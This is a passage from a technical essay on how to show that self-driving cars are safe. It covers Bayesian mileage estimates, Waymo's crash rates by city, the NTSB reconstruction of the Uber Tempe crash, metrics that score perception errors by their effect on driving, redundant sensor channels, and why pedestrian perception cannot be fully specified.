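The difference comes from the starting odds. An assessor who starts with a belief of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence, so the driving has to improve the odds only by a factor of 2.1. For an assessor who starts at 10%, the factor is 171. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Starting at 95% requires no miles, so the saving comes entirely from the initial belief.

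#### Where the 90% could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, records of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car safely. These subsystems might not use machine learning, so engineers could check them by conventional methods.

The backup that stops the car is the weakest part of the argument for a car with learned perception, because it still has to detect when to stop. If it uses the same learned perception to find a pedestrian, it may miss her for the same reason as the main system. Verifying its braking logic would then give little support to a 90% belief that the whole car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. An independent sensor check that uses no learned software would support that belief better, as long as it covered the dangerous cases.

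#### What one death does

A single death can greatly weaken a strong initial belief. With the same 90% belief and a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, one death raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor's 90% covers every rate from the floor up to the goal, so a sceptic may assign all of it to the possibility that the car is nearly perfect. A death makes that possibility very hard to believe, because such a car would almost never kill anyone.

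The result is therefore sensitive to the floor, which is hard to know. If the floor is one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million miles. The conventional calculation requires 435 million miles after one death, regardless of prior beliefs.

However many miles the cars drive without a death, the assessor cannot claim a death rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. No single prior is the most cautious for every question, either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst prior for predicting future failure-free operation differs from the worst prior for setting a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who uses one for the other purpose may get an answer that is too optimistic.

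### Whether all the miles have the same rate

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but Waymo's total combines many software versions and five metropolitan areas. Waymo points out that this is routine in vehicle-safety research, where studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining them is reasonable for estimating how many crashes a technology has prevented overall, but less useful for deciding whether to release the next version. Waymo relies on a separate safety process for that decision.

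A combined rate is an average weighted by mileage. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, and its newest version drove 15 million of them. The whole record supports a rate below 1 death per 100 million miles. The new version's miles alone support only a rate below 20 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about eighteen times the human rate.

The human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so a new software version needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats human drivers. If the whole fleet switched at once, this would take less than four weeks at the rate it was driving in early 2026. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

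Detecting whether an update made the car worse takes much longer than checking that it still beats human drivers. Suppose an update doubles Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over 10 million miles, the company would expect about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. An alarm set at 12 crashes would catch the doubling 69% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate hadn't changed. Serious-injury crashes are so much rarer that the same test would need about 600 million miles. By then, the fleet would already have had many of the extra crashes the alarm was meant to prevent.

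Outsiders cannot even calculate a crash rate for any one software version, because Waymo's downloadable data give mileage by location but not by version.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. The surface-street results are therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, where higher speeds leave less time for perception and make crashes more severe.

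### How much the rate varies between cities

Jang's insurance model tests the constant-rate assumption. Its data cover about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, and reported crash rates range from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. When Jang left out one city and predicted its crashes from a single rate for the others, the prediction was poor.

Some of this variation probably comes from the mileage estimates. Waymo does not publish miles for that exact period, so Jang divided the total according to each city's share of all miles driven up to December 2025. Phoenix has a large share because service there began early, but much of the recent growth was elsewhere. Comparing those shares with Waymo's totals for June 2026 gives each city's share of the miles driven in the first half of 2026, which changes the rates considerably:

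| City | Crashes | Jang's rate per million miles | Rate using early-2026 mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The true rates probably lie between the two columns, since only part of the period falls in 2026. Even in the last column, San Francisco's rate is about 50% higher than Phoenix's, and there are too many crashes for the difference to be due to chance. The difference between the cities seems real, but smaller than in Jang's figures.

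Predictions for new cities are much less certain. Jang's model weights existing cities by how closely their roads, population and crash history resemble those of the new one. For Miami, its 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the upper end is about 250 times the lower. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2, which is hard to believe because they are far below the rate in every city where Waymo already operates. The wide intervals are more believable, because four cities are too few to predict the crash rate in a fifth.

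### What an old record says about a new version

An old record still has some value after an update or a move to a new city, provided there is reason to think that the new conditions are no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by adding a second belief: a probability φ that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The new version then needs the following death-free miles to support the same claim:

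| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the starting belief that the new version is no worse than the old one is only 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version's assessment started from a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal.

More driving by the old version barely reduces the requirement. If it had 271 million death-free miles instead of 69 million, the requirement at 80% would fall only from 170 million miles to about 162 million. The remaining 20% allows for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is slightly too dangerous. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version was excellent, but it does not rule out that the new one is worse. With enough old miles, the requirement begins to rise.

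An update may not fix the problem it was meant to fix, as regulators' doubts about Waymo's school-bus update suggest. Retraining a perception network can also improve its average performance while making it worse at recognising something rare. Confidence in an update therefore has to come from evidence about that update, such as tests that run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes.

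The detail in the old record also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an onboard monitor that allows or blocks the car's planned action. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one. If it makes one mistake after a long run of correct decisions, and the log records only that a failure occurred, a cautious assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further correct decisions.

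After a monitor makes a mistake, an assessor may never regain confidence in it if the log records which kind of mistake it was. Without evidence to the contrary, a sceptic can assume that a good monitor practically never makes that kind of mistake, so one example is enough to show that this monitor isn't good. If there is evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake, the assessor can regain confidence, but this can still take about a thousand times as many correct decisions as the assessor would calculate from a log that doesn't record the kind of mistake. An assessment that is meant to be cautious can therefore be far too optimistic if it leaves out the type of failure.

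Salako and Muhammad study individual software decisions and do not convert their results into miles or crashes. Crash totals are also limited, because they don't separate crashes caused by missing a pedestrian from crashes caused by braking when nothing was there.

They also examine the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. Real driving has long easy stretches, such as a run of dry days on familiar streets, in which even a poor system may make no mistakes. When the assessor allows for this, a clean record increases confidence at first, but a very long one reduces it, because a long easy stretch becomes a more likely explanation for it than a good monitor. The results apply only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions, unless the assessor adds a model of how the change affects the failure rate.

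## What a vehicle's crash record says about its perception

A driverless fleet may have few crashes because its perception is excellent, or because it drives so cautiously that the errors of mediocre perception rarely cause crashes. The crash rate can be the same in both cases, so premise 3, which draws a conclusion about perception from the vehicle's crash record, needs evidence about what happens between a perception error and a crash.

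Low speed keeps some perception errors out of the crash record. A car that can stop in 4.1 metres from 17 mph needs 17.5 metres from 35 mph, so the slower car can recover from a late detection that would cause a serious crash at the higher speed. A map can supply a stop sign that the cameras miss, and a planner that slows down beside parked vans gives the detector more time. Other drivers can also prevent a collision by braking, and pedestrians by stepping back. A remote employee sometimes helps when the software cannot resolve a situation.

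A vehicle with good perception can also crash because it plans poorly. By Waymo's account, the Santa Monica collision may be an example. If so, it adds to the fleet's crash record but isn't evidence of weak perception.

### Harm as a sum over situations

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, separate these effects by dividing driving into hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car. In simplified form, the rate of harm from perception errors is

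R = Σ Eₛ × Mₛ × Hₛ

where Eₛ is how often situation s occurs per million miles, Mₛ is the probability that perception fails in it, and Hₛ is the probability that the failure does harm. A crash record gives at best the total R, mixed with crashes that had nothing to do with perception.

Very different detectors can produce the same total. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 pedestrians per million miles who step out unexpectedly:

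| | Perception fails | Failure does harm | Harmful crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A, ordinary speeds | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Fleet B, very slow and cautious | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Fleet B after moving to faster roads | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |

Fleet B's detector fails fifty times as often as Fleet A's, but nobody could tell from the crash rates until Fleet B moved to different roads or changed its planner.

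#### Missed frames in a real detector

Salay and colleagues apply their method to a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second, in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 25 mph. Their simulation and calculations show that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software drops the vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 or so in the approach.

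The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues use the upper limits of the error ranges, 6.7% and 11%. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the estimated risk. The detector did slightly better in them, but the error range was wider because so few crowded frames were tested.

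The method gives an upper bound on the risk. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 metres, and a crash whenever the detector misses 14 frames. These assumptions allow up to about 320 crashes per million miles. Using the measured miss rates instead of their upper limits lowers the figure to about 2. This difference of more than 100 times therefore depends on how much test data the engineers have.

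Both figures assume that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues warn that this assumption is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses a strange-looking vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in all the others.

#### The pedestrian who is always missed

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a car can brake in time if it detects a pedestrian in at least one of ten frames. Its detector misses ordinary pedestrians in 5% of frames, independently each time, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But one pedestrian in 10,000 belongs to a kind that the detector never recognises, perhaps people carrying large boards that hide their outline. In a million encounters, the numbers are:

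| | Ordinary pedestrians | Never recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 999,900 | 100 |
| Share of frames missed | 5% | 100% |
| Expected encounters with all ten frames missed | 0.0000001 | 100 |

If one complete failure in five injures someone, the car injures 20 people, practically all of them in the second group. Yet that group lowers the detector's per-frame accuracy only from 95.00% to 94.99%. Cutting the ordinary miss rate from 5% to 2% would raise overall accuracy to nearly 98% but prevent almost no injuries, whereas teaching the detector to recognise the second group would remove nearly all the risk while raising accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

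Average accuracy therefore doesn't reflect whether errors cluster on the same people, or what happens when they do. Standard training also fails to account for this unless engineers give dangerous cases more weight or, as Abrecht and colleagues note, include them more often than they occur on the road. Both methods require engineers to know which cases to emphasise.

### Tempe, step by step

The Uber crash in Tempe shows how many parts of a system can contribute to one death. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's changing view of the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph:

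| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the neighbouring lane |
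| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; too late to steer, and the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The unstable classification was a perception failure, and the software made it much worse by discarding her past positions each time the classification changed. A few seconds of those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software could also predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

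The braking rules then removed most of the remaining chance to reduce the harm. At 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required harder braking than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. After the one-second delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked steadily at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second point, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

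Two backups were also missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The second backup was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

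After the crash, Uber simulated the scene with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The company had changed perception, prediction and braking together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning of the flaw. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode across all of Uber's test sites. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, although operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. If an alert operator braked for such a person, the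 flaw would not have appeared in the crash record.

### How many human crashes come from perception

Human crashes have mixed causes too. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, an IIHS study, estimated how many would disappear if cars had better perception and could not be drunk, ill or asleep. They sorted the driver-related causes of crashes into five groups:

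- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's speed
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as steering too sharply to avoid something
- incapacitation, including alcohol, illness and sleep

The data came from a national survey of 5,471 crashes between 2005 and 2007. The survey covered crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight for which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). Because it left out the early hours, it probably understates the role of alcohol and fatigue.

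Only 23% of crashes involved sensing and perceiving errors alone, and another 10% involved incapacitation, so eliminating both causes would prevent 33% of crashes. Planning and deciding errors contributed to 41% of all crashes, execution errors to 23% and prediction errors to 17%, and some crashes involved more than one of these. The 33% figure assumes that every car on the road is self-driving, and IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) adds that it would also require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction.

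IIHS uses the Tempe crash to illustrate the point, stating that the software eventually identified the woman correctly but then failed to predict her path. NTSB, however, found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The example still supports the study's argument because prediction and braking also failed, so by the study's reasoning, better perception alone could not be counted on to prevent such a crash.

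The industry objected on the day IIHS announced the study. PAVE, a group that promotes public education about automated vehicles, argued in its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study linked those behaviours to 38% of crashes. Adding the 34% in the first release gives 72%. Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2020) breaks that 34% into 24% for sensing and perceiving and 10% for incapacitation. The published paper later lowered the sensing and perceiving figure to 23%.

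PAVE's objection is fair, because the two-thirds figure depends on self-driving cars making decisions as people do. IIHS itself says designers could prevent the remaining crashes by putting safety ahead of speed and convenience. But the 72% figure is optimistic, mainly because it assumes that obeying the law would have prevented every crash that involved speeding or an illegal manoeuvre, even when the driver also misjudged a gap or lost control. It also counts crashes that involved both twice, though the published figures imply that this adds no more than about three percentage points. PAVE acknowledges that "we can only guess" at the technology's ultimate impact.

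#### What the estimate implies for Waymo

If better perception and freedom from incapacitation could prevent only about 33% of crashes, as estimated in 2020, then roughly half of the 68% reduction that IIHS later found for Waymo must come from something else, such as keeping to speed limits. This comparison is rough, because the 2020 estimate covers more severe crashes from a different period and assumes a road with no human drivers.

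The same study allows a rough test of premise 3. If perception errors alone cause 23% of the human injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, they cause about 0.87 per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes. So even if perception errors had caused every one of Waymo's injury crashes, they would still have caused fewer per mile than human perception errors do.

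Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure falls to 0.59, slightly below Waymo's total. But perception errors certainly didn't cause all of Waymo's crashes. Almost half were front-to-rear, and in most of those another driver probably ran into Waymo's car. The evidence therefore favours the claim that, on the streets where Waymo operates, its perception errors do less harm per mile than those of human drivers. It doesn't show that Waymo's perception makes fewer errors, because low speeds and cautious planning reduce the harm from each error. The human figure also includes errors made by distracted drivers.

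### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

Engineers can test the detector directly, rather than infer its quality from crashes, and give more weight to the errors that matter. The usual score, mean average precision, combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. Missing a pedestrian in front of the car can lower this score no more than missing one far behind it.

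*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a metric that runs a planner twice on the same scene, once with the objects people have labelled and once with the detector's output. The score measures how much the planner's probabilities for the car's future positions differ between the runs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q). If the detector misses a parked car on another street, the plan hardly changes, so the error barely affects the score.

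Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when it has the correct objects, but only 10% when the detector misses a pedestrian. The score is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. Now suppose the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, raising the chance of stopping from 10% to 90%. The score is again 1.76, because the method measures how much an error changes the driving, not how much harm it does. An unnecessary stop is usually much less dangerous than hitting someone.

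In the 2020 paper's human study, online workers compared different detection results for the same scene. They agreed with the planner-based score significantly more often than with existing scores. This suggests the score captures something people recognise as important, but the workers judged scenes, not crash outcomes.

The score also depends on the planner. A very cautious planner may slow down whether or not the detector finds a pedestrian, which makes a bad detector look harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends checking the planner thoroughly first, and comparing only scores obtained with the same planner. A good score may not hold for a car that drives faster.

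More recent methods are meant to account for danger more directly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a score that ignores hidden objects and those with little influence on the car's plan. It also measures errors at an object's corners instead of its centre, because the planner depends on where the free space ends. A 5-degree heading error hardly moves the edges of a detected pedestrian, but it puts the ends of a 12-metre trailer off by about half a metre, even if the centre is exactly right.

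This score ignores hidden objects, such as a pedestrian behind a van, but careful driving requires allowing for them. The score therefore needs to be paired with a separate test of how the system handles areas its sensors cannot see.

A car can detect an object correctly and still be unsafe if it gets the lanes wrong, because it needs to know whether the object is in its lane. *EPSM* (2025) gives object and lane detection a single safety score that accounts for how errors in each affect the other. On DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, this score identified safety-critical errors that conventional scores missed.

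*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures each perception error by the effort the car then needs to avoid a collision. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 25 metres away must brake at v²/2d, or 2 m/s², to stop in time. If the detector finds her a second late, the car needs 3.3 m/s². With a two-second delay, it needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Measuring effort therefore distinguishes a harmless delay from a disastrous one, which counting missed frames cannot do.

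These scores help engineers compare detectors before putting them in a car. But they are calculated on recorded scenes, in which the car cannot slow down and look again, and they cover only labelled objects. If the labellers overlook the same unusual pedestrian as the detector, the miss does not lower any of the scores.

### Independent channels and shared failures

Redundancy is another way to support a claim about perception without billions of test miles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed building separate sensing channels, such as one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and validating each on its own. If the car misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, neither channel has to be extremely reliable.

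Suppose each of two channels misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both miss it together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, engineers can support the claim for one channel with 30,000 failure-free hours, whereas testing the combined system directly would take 300 million.

The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If even a small share of each channel's failures also affects the other, the shared failures soon dominate:

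| Share of failures common to both channels | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 million |
| 0.1% | about 9 million |
| 1% | about 1 million |
| 10% | about 100,000 |

The channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose each is perfect in good weather but fails once in 100 hours in bad weather, which makes up 1% of driving. Each then averages one failure in 10,000 hours. If their failures within bad weather are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those hours. Over all driving, that is 0.01 × 0.0001, or once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two averages.

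Camera and lidar networks can also learn the same mistake from shared training labels, even though they use different sensors. If the training data has no electric scooters, for example, both networks may classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian and predict the wrong speed.

Engineers can test for some of these links by checking whether the two channels fail on the same recorded scenes. But to support the claim of one joint failure in 100 million hours by counting alone, they would need about 300 million hours without one. Separate validation was meant to avoid that much testing, and it is much more useful when engineers have a physical reason to expect the channels to fail independently. For example, darkness affects cameras but not lidar, which supplies its own light.

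The rule for combining the channels also matters. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an object will detect more people but also brake unnecessarily more often. Uber's braking delay in Tempe was meant to avoid such false alarms.

### When perception has no separate output

Many of these methods need a point where perception ends and the rest of the driving task begins. Waymo's encoder outputs a list of objects, which provides that point. Tesla and Wayve describe using a single network for the whole task, which need not have one.

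With a single network, engineers can still measure how often the car drives dangerously in a given situation, which is Mₛ × Hₛ, but they can no longer easily separate the two factors. If the car passes a pedestrian safely, it may have detected her, or it may have been going slowly enough anyway. Planner-centric scores are also hard to compute, because there is no list of objects to replace with the correct one. After a crash, investigators might not be able to produce a table like NTSB's for Tempe, which relied on the software recording a classification at each moment.

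Developers can train the network to report objects as an extra output. This helps with diagnosis, but an accurate report doesn't prove that the network used that information to choose a path. The network can also brake correctly for a pedestrian who is missing from the report. A more direct test is to remove a pedestrian from a recorded scene. If she was in the car's way and the planned path doesn't change, the network wasn't responding to her.

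Waymo's approach avoids only part of this problem. Because the company trains its modules together, the planner can learn to compensate for the encoder's recurring errors, or to rely on signals that don't appear in the list of objects. The planner may therefore make a safe decision despite a mistake in the list, or an unsafe one when the list is correct. Retraining can change how the planner uses the encoder's output, so engineers need to repeat both the perception tests and the driving tests on the new version.

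Joint training has a safety benefit because it penalizes a perception mistake more heavily if the mistake would change the car's path. But this helps only with situations in the training data. If people carrying large boards almost never appear in that data, training does little to teach the network to avoid them, whether or not it has a separate perception module.

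## What it would take to specify perception, and where specification stops

Engineers can train a network to recognise people carrying large boards only if someone first thinks of that case. With a complete specification, nobody would need to think of each case in advance, and engineers could check situations that no car had yet encountered, so premise 4 would depend much less on miles already driven. Perception has no complete specification, but engineers can specify parts of the task.

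### How conventional assurance uses a specification

Carmakers develop conventional software under ISO 26262, the industry standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process. Engineers list hazards, such as following another car too closely, and set a safety goal for each. They refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software. They check the design at each level against the level above, and later test the finished parts against the requirements.

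The process assumes that the safety requirements for each component are complete, a point that Salay and Czarnecki take from Spanfelner and colleagues. If a requirement leaves something out, lower-level checks are unlikely to find the omission, because they compare the software only with the requirement.

A braking controller fits this process well. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a study of requirements for machine-learning systems, pairs a learned pedestrian detector with a controller that follows fixed rules. Suppose such a controller must brake whenever stopping in time would require a deceleration of more than 3 m/s². If the car is travelling at v metres per second and a pedestrian is d metres ahead, the controller must brake when v²/(2d) > 3. At 10 metres per second, it must brake for someone 15 metres away but not yet for someone 20 metres away. The rule covers infinitely many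 combinations of speed and distance, and a tester can calculate whether the controller must brake for any of them.

But the controller needs d as an input. The detector has to work it out from camera pixels and laser points, and there is no formula a tester could use to calculate the correct value from the same data.

Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each legal input, and partial if it leaves some choice. They also estimated how many of the checking methods in ISO 26262 remain usable without one, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly:

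| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read how the software works | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people cannot read how the software works | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually has neither a complete specification nor a readable design, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would apply to it.

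A safety specification can allow several outputs for the same scene, but it must exclude every dangerous one. If the car drives safely whether the detector places a pedestrian at 14.8 or 15.2 metres, the specification can allow both.

### An attempt at "detect pedestrians"

A plausible perception requirement is that a detector report every pedestrian within 30 metres and place each one within 50 cm of their true position. Salay and colleagues cite an example in which researchers derived the 50 cm figure from the requirement that a car stop when a pedestrian is using a crossing. To test a detector against the perception requirement, engineers must first decide what counts as a pedestrian.

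Salay and Czarnecki give two kinds of condition. A sufficient condition identifies things that are almost certainly pedestrians, such as a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected. Wheelchair users and people with one arm are pedestrians too, but they don't meet it. A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, rules out anything that doesn't meet it, but dogs and litter bins meet this one too. Anything that meets the height condition but not the body-shape condition remains undecided.

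Some cases are hard for any such rule:

| Case | Difficulty | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume | The arms and legs are hidden, and the costume may be over 8 feet tall | Treat it as a person |
| A reflection in a shop window | The camera image may look just like a real person | Avoid braking for the reflection, but allow for a real person nearby |
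| A life-size poster on the side of a bus | The picture shows a complete human body | Track the bus and ignore the picture |
| Someone half hidden by a van | Only a foot or a shoulder is visible | React early, though nobody has fixed how much of the body must show |
| A child on a parent's shoulders | There are two heads in one outline | Avoid them both, whether it counts one person or two |

Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the height rule as a fallback, so that when the learned detector is unsure, the car treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. They say only that pedestrians are very likely to be under that height. The rule fails dangerously when a costume or stilts make a person taller than 8 feet, because the fallback would not treat them as a pedestrian.

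A photograph of a person and a photograph of a poster of that person can be almost identical, yet they require different outputs. No rule based on camera pixels alone can be right in both cases. Lidar can often tell them apart by showing that the poster is flat.

Writing the definition in formal logic doesn't solve this. A formula can define a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and a head, but engineers then have to define those body parts in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining a pedestrian that way. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

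### Why the attempt fails

Human categories such as "pedestrian" are vague. People nearly always agree on who is a pedestrian without having a definition, and Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that such categories depend on examples as well as rules. A company can settle some doubtful cases itself, such as by counting scooter riders as cyclists, but it will have to decide again when another unfamiliar kind of vehicle appears.

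Nobody can list all the inputs either. A small black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A short rule can cover even infinitely many inputs, as the braking rule does for speeds and distances, but nobody knows one that sorts images, and new kinds of object keep appearing on the roads.

The accuracy a car needs also depends on the driving situation. An error of 50 cm in a person's estimated position is harmless if they are standing 10 metres from the car's path, but it could be fatal if they are at the edge of it. Late detection matters more at higher speeds. A single accuracy requirement will therefore be too strict in many situations or too lax in some.

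### Why a training set is not a specification

A training set specifies the right output only for the examples in it, so even millions of labelled examples are not the full specification that developers might claim they are. Two networks can produce the right output for every example and still classify a new scooter rider differently, and the data then provide no reason to prefer either output.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that training can't serve as verification. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, so a close match shows only that training worked. A separate test set provides better evidence because it supports a statistical claim about other inputs collected in the same way. That claim still depends on whether engineers collected the right inputs and labelled them correctly.

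Practitioners find it hard to specify how data should be labelled and what the data should cover. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies in 2021 and 2022. One said that annotators, the people who label the data, get confused about which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes. Another asked what it would mean for the data to cover child pedestrians. Engineers could group the children by their size in the image or by their surroundings, and would also need enough variety among the children themselves. They can't judge whether the data contain enough children until they choose these criteria.

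Salay and Czarnecki propose writing requirements for the data as well, so that the examples cover the input range and the most dangerous situations, but someone still has to think of each category.

### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

A common picture of the problem has three overlapping circles: the behaviour people want from the car, the behaviour its specification describes, and the behaviour it actually has. In an ideal car, the three would coincide.

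ISO 26262 deals with differences between specified and actual behaviour. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a research review, this approach assumes that a vehicle is safe if it follows its specification perfectly. But the specification can be wrong. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a motorway driving system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. The system could pass every test based on that specification and still mishandle those signs.

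ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure because it deals with hazards from an inadequate specification as well as from the limits of the technology (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor automated cars, claims that both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 presuppose exhaustive requirements. The claim is fair to ISO 26262 but seems too strong for ISO 21448, which allows for gaps in the requirements (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). This allowance doesn't by itself show engineers where the gaps are.

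Learned software can also behave well in cases the specification doesn't cover. A network may stop the car for a person in a dinosaur costume even though no requirement mentions costumes. This helps explain how a fleet can have a good crash record with an incomplete specification. But without a specification, engineers can't tell in advance which unfamiliar cases the network will get right.

### Making the task easier to specify

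One remedy is to set a simpler requirement. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The obstacle requirement covers every pedestrian, including the one in the dinosaur costume, even if engineers never anticipated costumes. They argue that engineers could specify it precisely and meet it with lidar, radar and conventional programming. They recommend using machine learning only where a conventional program is inadequate.

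The obstacle requirement guarantees less than it seems to. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop within 10 metres only from about 20 mph or less. "Obstacle" also has unclear cases, such as a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam, and a car that braked for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it. The car also needs to know what an object is to predict its movement, because a person, unlike a litter bin, may step off the kerb. In Tempe, the software detected the woman in good time but predicted her path wrongly.

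Another remedy is to restrict the ODD. Excluding snow or motorways removes a huge number of inputs. But a written ODD has to be finite, and Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020) that anything physically possible can happen on a road. Even on a motorway, where cycling is illegal, a car may meet a cyclist. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* reports that no method is known for defining an ODD completely.

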